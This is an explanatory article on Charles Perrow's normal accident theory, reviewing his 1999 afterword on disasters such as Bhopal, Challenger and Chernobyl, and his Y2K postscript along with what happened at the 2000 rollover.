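# Charles Perrow's 1999 Afterword and Y2K Postscript to Normal Accidents

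## Normal accident theory and the 1999 edition

*Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* is a study of industrial, transport and military accidents by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow. Basic Books published it in 1984. Perrow argued that in some technologies, nuclear power plants above all, a serious accident will happen sooner or later because of how the parts of the system fit together, however skilled and careful the operators are. He called such an event a normal accident, or a system accident. He used "normal" to mean built into the system, regardless of how often it happens, and wrote in the introduction, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

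Princeton University Press published the updated edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999) on 17 October 1999, eleven weeks before 1 January 2000. It has two new parts. The afterword, which starts on page 353, uses Perrow's theory to review fifteen years of major accidents and the research on them, including the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor explosion. The postscript, which starts on page 388, applies the theory to an event that had not yet happened. It discusses the Y2K problem, the risk that software and chips storing years as two digits would misread 2000 and fail, which Perrow considered the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. The older chapters seem to have kept their page numbers, because passages that a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* cited from the first edition are on the same pages in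 the 1999 edition.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Its opposite is linearity, where parts interact in an expected and visible sequence. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, delay or alternatives between parts, so that a failure in one quickly spreads to others. Perrow defined each property by a list of features and repeated the lists in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*.

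| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts kept apart |
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several others) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
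| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| No delays possible in processing | Delays possible |
| Fixed order of steps | Order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Alternative methods |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment, staff | Slack available |
| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
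| Substitutions limited and designed in | Substitutions also turn up by luck |

Perrow's list of features of complex systems includes closeness. His example is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine room, but oil could get from one to the other because they were close together.

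Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Building fighter planes is difficult, but Perrow classed it as linear. He warned that the distinction between linear and complex systems is one of degree, since linear interactions far outnumber complex ones in every system. An interaction outside the normal production sequence is not necessarily complex either. For example, if a crane's cable snaps while its load hangs over a boiler, the operator can see what will happen next.

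Perrow crossed the two properties in a chart with four cells. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When part of it gives way, the failure brings down other parts, but engineers can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Though its parts affect one another in unexpected ways, it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a mistaken decision. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, and a failure in the middle will not combine in a surprising way with another near the end.

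Perrow placed systems on the chart by his own judgment, and some placements are less obvious than these. He put power grids in the same cell as dams, as linear and tightly coupled. If that is right, a grid failure should spread fast, but along paths that engineers can follow. This matters for Y2K because power plants depended on computers and embedded chips.

A system's place in Perrow's classification can also change. He thought that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were feasible, and that the jet engine was more linear than the piston engine. He also thought most industries move away from the dangerous combination of complex interactions and tight coupling as they gain experience.

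### Normal accidents and component failure accidents

Even in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, most accidents are what Perrow called component failure accidents, in which the links between the failures were foreseeable and people could therefore have prevented the accident. To call an accident normal, one has to show that nobody had anticipated how the failures would interact and that trying harder would not have prevented it.

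The model case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A course review of *Normal Accidents* from Ohio University describes the sequence, which took thirteen seconds. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through a seal and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier blocked the flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. The control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed, because its light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

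Three of the four failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow argued that the plant's staff could have handled any of them separately. Together, the failures misled the operators, who followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. The President's Commission on the accident named "inappropriate operator action" as the major cause. Perrow thought people could reach that verdict only in hindsight, once they knew where the water was going.

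Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, described a normal accident as one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the failures interact and cascade anyway. Taken literally, this would exclude Three Mile Island, since Perrow also wrote that people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard. He argued that even if they had, an accident would have come eventually. The theory depends on this counterfactual, which is difficult to check because an investigator who finds sloppy work can rarely show what would have happened without it.

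### The 46-cent chip

The 1984 book also includes a computer example, from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), that shows complexity and coupling in a system that ultimately did not fail. NORAD collected data from satellites and radars and passed warnings of missile attack to other command posts, including the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

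In the book, the chip story comes soon after an earlier false alarm, on 9 November 1979, and the two are easy to confuse. Official reports give them different causes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, attributes the November alarm to simulated attack data that had got into the live computers, and the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 to the chip. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, the auditing office of Congress, gives the same dates and causes. They fit Perrow's account, in which the second chip alarm follows the first by three days. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, adds a six-second alarm on 28 May and attributes it to the same device.

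NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent integrated circuit failed in the multiplexer, the device that put the messages together, 2s randomly replaced some of the zeros in messages to some of the posts.

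At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff saw no sign of a launch. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

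The incident had several of the complex features on Perrow's list. The line check and the attack warning shared a format and a circuit, so a fault in one could be mistaken for the other. Information was also indirect, because NORAD knew what it had told its equipment to send but had no display of what actually went out. Perrow compared this with the valve light at Three Mile Island. Coupling was tight in that land-based missiles would take about thirty minutes to arrive and submarine missiles less, so the crews had to move before anyone understood the signal.

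The command posts caught the error because they didn't rely only on data processed by NORAD. The satellites that detect the heat of a missile's motor and the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four main posts, and neither showed a launch. The false data also differed from one post to the next and followed no pattern that an attack would produce. Within minutes every post had concluded that the warning was false. The posts had plenty of practice at sorting false signals from real ones. In 1979 alone they held 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America and 1,544 routine ones about other events. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its launch was part of a procedure already under way.

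It is debatable whether this was a near miss of the normal kind. Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had worked, because people judged the data correctly. GAO called the failures preventable, and in a sense they obviously were, since NORAD changed the format of the filler message and installed a display of its outgoing traffic. But it made both changes after the alarms, when people knew where to look. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the political scientist Scott Sagan treated the alarms as normal accidents and complained that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip. He seems right about the chip, as chips fail and this one did harm only because of the message design. It is less clear that nobody could have foreseen the danger of testing a line with a blank attack warning.

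### Common-mode failure and safety devices

On 3 June the false data reached the command posts through the multiplexer, but the true satellite data used to check it bypassed that device. If the satellite data had also passed through the multiplexer, the same fault could have disabled the check. That would have been a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up.

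Engineers usually defend against failure with redundancy, which means adding backups. Perrow drew on an article by E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that common-mode failures result from adding complexity to designs. Perrow found this ironic because designers often add the complexity to prevent those same failures. Each new device can itself fail and can interact with the other parts. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A safety device may also act when it should not. On one of the Ranger moon probes, a short in a testing circuit had drained the power supply by the time the craft arrived.

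People also respond to safety devices. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, cites the book's example of radar at sea. Ships that would once have slowed down in fog went through it at speed, and some collided. Here the device adds to production pressure, the pressure to run faster or cheaper, which makes small failures more likely.

Dulac and colleagues, who are safety engineers, accept this account of redundancy but think Perrow concluded too much from it. They object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that it is among the least effective. Designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling, or give connectors different shapes so that nobody can wire them wrongly, and such measures often make a system simpler. NORAD's new message format, for example, removed a dangerous resemblance, whereas the new monitors and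 checking programs added equipment that could itself go wrong. The objection is strong against any claim that safety work must add complexity, but weaker against Perrow's policy advice, which includes this kind of redesign.

### Abandon, shrink or redesign

Perrow thought better management would not solve the problem either, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite forms of organisation, and he found no way to have both at once. Tightly coupled systems need central control, since responses must be immediate and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is also complex, operators need discretion, because only those close to an unusual combination of small failures have a chance of understanding it.

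How to handle a system then depends on how much harm it could cause, which the chart does not show. Perrow considered who the victims would be as well as how many, and gave most weight to bystanders and future generations, who never agreed to the risk. Where a single accident could kill hundreds or contaminate large areas, he wanted society to abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He wanted nuclear weapons and nuclear power abandoned. His later encyclopedia entry gives examples of milder measures, such as moving plants away from cities or ending the storage of spent fuel on top of reactors, a practice for which he saw no engineering need. He also wrote there that American power companies had enlarged a small naval reactor design to an unsafe size for economic reasons.

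The law journal's reviewer admired the analysis of organisations but found the economics "vague and superficial". Perrow conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause serious economic dislocation, but said only that this might be better than contaminating a populated area. He expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. The Chernobyl disaster happened two years later, though it was not a normal accident by his own test.

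## The afterword: did later disasters fit the theory?

Perrow did not think the great disasters of the 1980s confirmed his theory. In *Accidents, Normal*, which looks back on the afterword, he named four that came after the 1984 book: the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. He wrote that none was truly a system accident, that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in each case, and that "all were clearly avoidable".

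In March 2000, however, a notice of the new edition in *Technology Review* said that these same disasters had borne out Perrow's warnings about complexity and tight coupling "perfectly". The publisher's description also uses Chernobyl as an illustration, because tests of a new safety system there helped cause the meltdown. A disaster in a complex, tightly coupled system can still be a preventable component failure accident, but the confusion is understandable because Perrow's chart puts chemical plants, space missions and nuclear plants among such systems. It puts marine transport, and so the Exxon Valdez, among the linear ones.

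### Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Broughton, in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, puts the immediate deaths at 3,800 or more, and Perrow puts the total at 4,000 to 10,000. The following March, the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* reported the company's explanation that between 120 and 240 gallons of water had entered a storage tank, "inadvertently or deliberately", and heated the contents.

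Perrow's verdict that Bhopal was not a normal accident seems right, because the evidence suggests that the company made too little effort to prevent it. An investigation by the New York Times (1985) blamed the company's management, training, equipment and emergency procedures, and found similar deficiencies at several American plants. Some early commentary came close to calling the disaster a normal accident. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, thought it should make people question whether designers can ever know enough about a complex chemical process to make it totally safe. The chemical engineer and reporter Praful Bidwai, quoted in the campaigning magazine Multinational Monitor (1987), called the plant "grossly underdesigned" and said that good maintenance and operation, which the plant evidently lacked, could not have averted the disaster even if every device had worked as designed.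 This criticism is consistent with Perrow's verdict, because engineers could have improved the design.

### Why there has been only one Bhopal

Perrow still used Bhopal to extend his theory. Hundreds of chemical plants had had the potential for such a disaster for decades, yet it had happened only once. He concluded that catastrophes are hard to produce because, much as in his account of normal accidents, many things have to come together in just the right way. The Bhopal plant held a large volume of toxic material, and the wind blew the gas towards people who lived nearby in houses that let it in. They had no warning and did not know what the gas was, and the plant's emergency effort was inadequate. Perrow argued that if any one of these conditions had been absent, the accident might not have become a catastrophe.

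In Perrow's other examples, the harm also depended on circumstances such as timing and warning. A cloud of explosive vapour drifted over a Florida suburb at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. The 1974 explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical plant in England happened on a Saturday, when few workers were on site and most of the townspeople were away shopping. Nobody had warned the 3,000 people who died when the Vaiont dam in Italy failed, whereas a few hours' warning before the Teton dam in Idaho failed kept the deaths there to a few. Another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had an accident similar to Bhopal's, but less gas escaped, it was somewhat less toxic, and few people were outdoors. Hospitals treated about 100 people.

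After the two Union Carbide accidents, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential. None of them had Bhopal's other conditions. Perrow took the figure from a 1989 *New York Times* article. It supports the claim that most dangerous releases do not become catastrophes, though 17 is a small number. Even if every release had the same independent 16 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, a series of 17 would include no catastrophes about one time in twenty.

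The extension concerns the consequences of accidents. It applies to component failure accidents as much as to normal ones, because wind direction doesn't depend on how complex a plant is. It matters to the theory because it makes a short list of catastrophes poor evidence that risky systems rarely fail. Perrow suspected that elites kept building such systems partly because mass deaths were rare.

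### Challenger: culture or power

Challenger broke up soon after launching in cold weather on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, with a second ring as a backup to the first. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second, and that the backup had convinced the decision makers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first ring failed. This closely matches Perrow's argument about redundancy, but Challenger was not a normal accident, because engineers had seen the danger and opposed the launch the night before.

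The afterword takes up a dispute over why the launch went ahead anyway. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to what she called the normalization of deviance. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, both engineers and managers had judged the damage acceptable, and each safe return made the next judgment easier. In her account, the people who approved the launch were following the organisation's ordinary procedures.

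Perrow thought this left out the most important factor, power. In his account, on pages 379 and 380 of *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, the engineers pounded tables and raised their voices, and managers told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. He noted that people who had since left the organisation described the night quite differently from those who had stayed, and he read Vaughan's own evidence as showing the exercise of power. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote. He also thought she had ignored reports of waste and corruption at NASA.

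There is evidence for both accounts. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, which allowed flights to go ahead with problems that were not fully resolved. Accepting known defects was therefore routine, as Vaughan's explanation requires. They also quote an account that supports Perrow, in which NASA's need to justify its budget sped up the launch schedule and cut the time for maintenance and testing. But Perrow complicated his own account by conceding that the engineers, surprised by the pressure, failed to arrange their data from all the launches in a way that would have made the effect of temperature hard to dispute.

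Vaughan's account seems to better explain why the flaw remained in 1986, after years of decisions that engineers had mostly supported, while Perrow's better explains why the objections failed that night. The choice between them also affects how Challenger fits the theory. If managers overrode a clear warning, the accident was plainly avoidable. If most of those involved sincerely believed they were flying within safe limits, it is less clear what trying harder would have meant, and the case moves somewhat closer to a normal accident.

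### Nuclear weapons and high reliability theory

The afterword also discusses research that used or challenged the theory. The main rival was high reliability theory, the view that training, learning, redundancy and a culture of safety let some organisations run hazardous systems almost without failure. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others developed it by studying organisations with good safety records, including two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control.

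In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested normal accident theory and high reliability theory against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system, and found high reliability theory inadequate. He gave two reasons why safety efforts had failed. First, people in such organisations work with unclear goals and limited understanding, so solutions are often matched to problems almost by chance. Second, groups within the organisations pursue their own interests, which made training ineffective, often kept the organisations from learning from accidents, and made some of the lessons they did draw counterproductive. Perrow admitted that he should have stressed the first reason more in 1984 and that Sagan had recognised the second better than he had.

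Sagan's cases are less decisive than this suggests. As Leveson and colleagues observe, a reader can take the same near misses as evidence of luck or of a robust, well-defended system. Both theories are consistent with the fact that nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

Dulac and colleagues argue that the organisations used as evidence for high reliability theory are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. If such systems are safe, that supports Perrow. The advice given in high reliability theory also supports his theory. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), a resilient organisation arranges its work so that a loss of electrical power does not completely block the flow of cooling water, which amounts to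 loosening the coupling. Leveson and colleagues add that researchers who study only organisations with good records cannot tell whether the practices they observe made those organisations safe.

### The refinery study

Case studies of this kind depend heavily on the judgment of whoever selects and reads the cases. Frederick Wolf, a chemical engineer, and his academic advisers, among them Eli Berniker, tried instead to measure the theory's variables in American petroleum refineries. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes the method. Wolf modelled a refinery as a set of process units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where the pipes connect and operators monitor flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity representing the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries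 with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

Wolf's result is the best quantitative support for the theory, but it does not establish the theory's central claim. Wolf counted releases, fires and explosions of all kinds, and many of these may have been preventable component failures. The largest and most complex refineries in the sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years. Large, old plants have more equipment that can leak, and more of it is worn, so one has to control for size and age before attributing the difference to complexity.

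On page 364, Perrow quotes the finding that those old refineries became complex through "historical accretion", as people modified, added and linked processes over a longer period than anyone could remember. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes a passage in which the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, a persistent critic of Perrow, relies on the same finding.

In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) followed 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's resources were related to its accidental releases (p = .01). Wolf treated resources as a factor in coupling, because a plant with few spare people or supplies has little slack. Tight coupling may therefore come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry of the process. If so, Perrow's distinction between accidents caused by the system and those caused by management is less clear than his verdicts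 on the four disasters imply.

### The helicopters over Iraq

Of the newer cases in the afterword, a military one comes closest to a normal accident. In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. (Perrow dates this to 1991, and in both his accounts he puts it in Iran.) The weather was clear, the helicopters were on an announced flight, and there had been no fighting in the area for months. The crew of a radar plane overhead said they knew of no friendly helicopters there. The fighter pilots flew past for a look, mistook the helicopters for Russian ones and fired.

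Scott Snook of West Point, who studied the case, called it a normal accident without any failures. Over three years of safe daily operations, the fighter pilots, radar crews and army helicopter units had each departed from written procedures in small ways that saved effort or solved local problems. Snook named this "practical drift". Each departure was harmless on its own, but together they left the groups working from different assumptions. Perrow distinguished this failure of coordination between several groups from the single accumulating deviation in Vaughan's explanation of Challenger. He also admired how Snook linked the individual, the group and the system.

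Leveson and colleagues describe a spacecraft loss in which every part also did its job. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, they produced a burst of false signals, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. Leveson and colleagues conclude that Perrow was wrong to define accidents in terms of failures.

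The shootdown fits Perrow's theory well on complexity, but its fit on tight coupling is more doubtful, because it is not obvious why pilots on a clear, quiet day could not have waited.

### Production pressure

If most disasters are preventable, Perrow had to explain why people do not prevent them. He put much of the blame on production pressure, which he thought was growing with global competition, privatisation and deregulation. A pure normal accident can happen without this pressure, but the pressure gives small failures more chances to combine. Perrow's example was the petrochemical industry, where companies hand the riskiest maintenance to contractors whose workers have less training and experience. These workers' deaths do not appear in the industry's safety statistics.

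He also described how financial decisions made far from a plant can make it less safe. The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, collected premiums in dozens of currencies and found that it could make more money by moving funds between them than by insuring property carefully. It hired more traders and cut the number of property inspectors, and the inspectors who remained had reason to accept riskier properties because these brought in more premiums to trade with. Losses rose, but trading profits more than covered them, while the public suffered the extra fires and explosions. Insurers had traditionally pushed their clients to be safe, but Swiss Re now had less reason to do so. The mechanism is plausible, and the afterword cites a survey that documents a rise in large losses in the oil and chemical industries, though such a rise could have several causes.

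### What would count against the theory?

The four verdicts leave Perrow open to the obvious objection that it is hard to see how any disaster could refute his theory. After a disaster in a complex, tightly coupled system, a defender of the theory can either call it a normal accident or blame a careless manager and set the case aside.

*The limits of normal accident theory* (Hopkins, 1999) argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it has very little relevance to policy. It also objects to attempts to expand the theory with ideas about power and group interests, which Hopkins believes replace it. This objection applies to much of the afterword, since power and interests explain Challenger and much of Sagan's material whether or not complexity and coupling played a part. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins,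 2001) challenges the theory's founding case, and if management failure explains that accident too, the theory loses its best-known example.

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with industries' accident rates. They expected complex, tightly coupled industries to have high rates, but found that commercial aviation has a very low one, while mining, which Perrow classed as loosely coupled, is dangerous. They also cite chemical plants as dangerous, but wrongly treat them as part of the manufacturing that Perrow put in the safe corner. His chart puts them with nuclear plants. Perrow did not claim that complex systems have more accidents of every kind, and he said that mining accidents are mostly component failures. But the critics' deeper complaint holds, because Perrow classified whole industries even though designs within an industry differ, and he admitted in 1984 that he might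 have inferred the placements from how often accidents occurred. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without testing new systems with more rigorous concepts.

The theory can reasonably be defended against the four disasters. Perrow always said that component failure accidents are far more common, and which accidents become famous depends largely on things like wind and population. If one serious accident in ten were normal, a figure chosen purely for illustration, four disasters picked at random would include no normal accident about two times in three. The normal accidents in the 1984 book were also mostly smaller events in chemical plants, aircraft and ships, or close calls at nuclear plants. This defense means, however, that the four disasters can't be used to support the theory either.

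Hindsight is a further difficulty. Perrow warned about it with the story of the West Virginia plant, which safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before its accident and afterwards found to be "an accident waiting to happen". Yet in 2012 he used nearly the same words about Fukushima, and grouped it with Bhopal, Chernobyl, Exxon Valdez and BP's Gulf of Mexico oil spill as the result of management failures. He also complained that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking how many plants had the same conditions and no accident. His own verdicts are open to the same complaint, because although the evidence of bad management in these cases is strong, nobody has shown how much worse it was than at similar plants that had no accident.

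In 2012 Perrow wrote that complexity and coupling had "aided" such disasters without causing them. This claim is more modest than the 1984 book's and easier to test. A finding that simpler and more loosely coupled plants were no safer than others with similar hazards and management would count against it. Wolf's study of refineries is a start on such a test, and Sammarco has shown that researchers can measure complexity elsewhere. He had 32 people operate simulated versions of a lighting control system, and they found the more complex versions less predictable and harder to use.

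The stronger claim, that some accidents will happen however hard everyone tries, remains much harder to test. Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that the book contains a second message that may matter more. He finds the book's technological determinism too narrow to account for the social side of accidents. His *Post Normal Accident* has chapters called "One Book, Two Theses" and "Errors from the Top", and Perrow himself, in the afterword, put most of the blame for the disasters on those at the top.

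## The Y2K postscript and what happened

In the postscript Perrow applied his theory to Y2K before the date arrived, whereas investigators had already worked out the causes of the four disasters he judged in the afterword. That makes Y2K a fairer test of the theory, though the result turned out to be hard to interpret.

### The two-digit year

For decades programmers stored years as two digits, so 1999 became 99. Suppose a pension program calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1934, it gets 99 − 34 = 65 in 1999 and starts paying the pension. In 2000 it gets 00 − 34 = −34. It may then reject the record, or drop the minus sign and treat the pensioner as a 34-year-old.

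Programs that calculate with future dates could fail before 2000. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson encountered the problem in 1986 while working for a bank. Anderson (1999) recalls in *The Millennium Bug* that the bank's computer security manager noticed that its new accounting package would fail first on 180-day deposits, 180 days before the new year, then on 90-day deposits, and finally on current accounts. The bank's leaders refused to reconsider, and the manager resigned.

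Two-digit years made sense at first because they saved storage. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) puts the cost of leasing a megabyte of disk storage in 1963 at about $175 a month, and estimates that the shorter years saved around 1 percent of data space. IBM's System/360 computers of 1964 had room for four-digit years. But Honeywell was selling a cheap machine that imitated an older IBM model, so IBM made the System/360 run the old programs too, with their two-digit years. After that, programmers kept reusing code that worked.

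Wolf's old refineries had grown by accretion, and Perrow writes that it had been "similar with computer programs and embedded chips" (*Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow, 1999, p. 364).

The obvious repair was to find every two-digit year and add the missing digits, but this was laborious. According to a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books, date fields were buried in obscure places in many kinds of programs, and some 50 billion microchips sat in medical devices, industrial controls and other equipment, with almost no way to find out how many had the fault. A cheaper repair kept the two digits and gave the program a pivot year. With a pivot of 30, the program would read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999.

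This could cause new faults. In a comment on *The misallocation of scepticism* (2006), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin (as John Q), a former Y2K auditor described applications in which different programmers had chosen different pivots. If one module used 30 and another 15, the first would read a loan ending in "20" as ending in 2020, and the second as ending in 1920. This is a small example of Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new interactions.

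### Perrow's argument

IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) quotes the core of the postscript. Perrow wrote that Y2K "could be the quintessential Normal Accident", a hedge that the publisher's description leaves out. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot fully anticipate the small failures to read the date correctly.
2. Nobody can imagine how those failures will interact.
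3. The systems in which they occur depend heavily on one another and are tightly coupled.
4. The failures can therefore set off a cascade.

The first premise was almost certainly true, given the number of programs and chips. The argument depended most on the third, which was the least secure. Perrow had developed his theory mainly from case studies of individual plants, ships and aircraft, which offered little evidence on whether banks, power companies and telephone networks were tightly coupled to one another.

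Electric power was one of Perrow's main worries. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, had called the industry "ready" for Y2K in a report. Perrow objected that this meant only ready to cope with problems, not to avoid them. He also objected to the report's emphasis on continuing deregulation when the industry should have been dealing with Y2K.

The complaint about the word was fair, since *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) describes the same ambiguity in corporations' assurances. At a conference in January 2000, someone asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute, rather crossly, why the industry had not told people that the grid would work. Weiss replied that they had been fairly confident but "We might have missed something." Anderson had found that some power engineers thought the central systems easy to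 fix and the remote switchgear hopeless, while others thought the reverse.

Perrow also explained in advance how he would interpret the outcome. He called Y2K a "rare potential disaster that we can see coming" and expected it to provide "a kind of test of the robustness of societies". According to the notice in *Technology Review*, Perrow thought that breakdowns and social chaos would support his view that critical systems were too computerised and too tightly linked. A quiet New Year would mean either that systems were less interdependent than people had thought or, more likely, that the preparations had worked. It would therefore have counted against the theory only under the explanation he considered less likely.

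### Was it the quintessential normal accident?

The label fits badly in one respect, because everybody knew what caused the Y2K problem and which hour would draw the most attention. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the Australian Treasury as saying that the timing was "known precisely", so firms could plan alternatives.

Advance notice reduces surprise and can also loosen a tightly coupled system. Operators who have two years to prepare for a particular night can create slack by putting extra staff on duty, building up stocks and switching off whatever they do not need. "Quintessential" was therefore the wrong word for Y2K, because Y2K was a foreseen common cause, even if its consequences might have been unforeseeable, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that an accident had begun.

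Perrow also classed power grids as linear in his own chart, so even a date failure that spread quickly through a grid would not be a normal accident.

A date fault shared by many parts could make a power grid more complex in Perrow's sense, since his list of complex features includes common-mode connections. Umpleby reports that only six to eight manufacturers made the load-balancing control systems used in power and water networks, gas pipelines, and chemical and nuclear plants. One faulty product could have failed in all of these on the same night. The small number of manufacturers also made repairs easier, because engineers had few products to check. But parts that share a fault do not necessarily affect one another. If twenty substations record the wrong date, operators have the same problem in twenty places, and they understand it. The grid becomes complex in Perrow's sense only if the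 failures combine to mislead operators, for instance if monitoring data go wrong while generators are shutting down. The shared fault probably made grids somewhat more complex, but not as complex as nuclear plants.

Better reasons to doubt the chart's placement have nothing to do with dates. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out that a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in frequency measurements in Albany, but also that operators can replace one source of electricity with another when demand is low, which loosens the coupling. The National Research Council's *Technology Risk as a Socially Embedded Issue* (2007) describes how computer trouble at an Ohio utility contributed to the August 2003 blackout. The IT staff thought they had restored the systems and did not speak to the control room operators, who were unknowingly relying on out-of-date data. Perrow listed such indirect information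 as a feature of complex systems.

### The rollover

The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide figures are rougher. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, put private spending at $200 billion, while Umpleby cites a total of $500 billion.

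The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported failures but no serious disruption. In the United States, Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, emergency telephone lines had problems in several places, and a spy satellite system temporarily worked less well. The Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, and a nuclear power plant abroad had problems that did not affect safety. Umpleby reports that 80 percent of failures were insignificant, 16 percent briefly interrupted a service, and 4 percent interrupted one significantly.

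The true number of incidents was certainly higher than reported. Companies had no reason to publicise failures they could fix, and 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported many there. But none of these accounts describes a cascade through several industries, which would have been much harder to hide than a billing error.

The power industry came closest to a direct test of Perrow's fear. Some generating equipment failed, but other plants supplied the missing electricity through the network, and customers had no outages. The links between plants helped to contain the failures. But the same failures would have been a harder test on a cold working day, because demand that night was unusually low. Many organisations had switched off equipment, and according to one report, consumption was a third of its normal level.

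### Why so little happened

Quiggin, who had argued in the Australian press in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated, made the fullest case for the sceptics in *The Y2K scare* (2005). The paper points to places that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, as did many small firms and schools. None of them had significant trouble. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that people should have waited and fixed whatever broke, except in a few critical systems.

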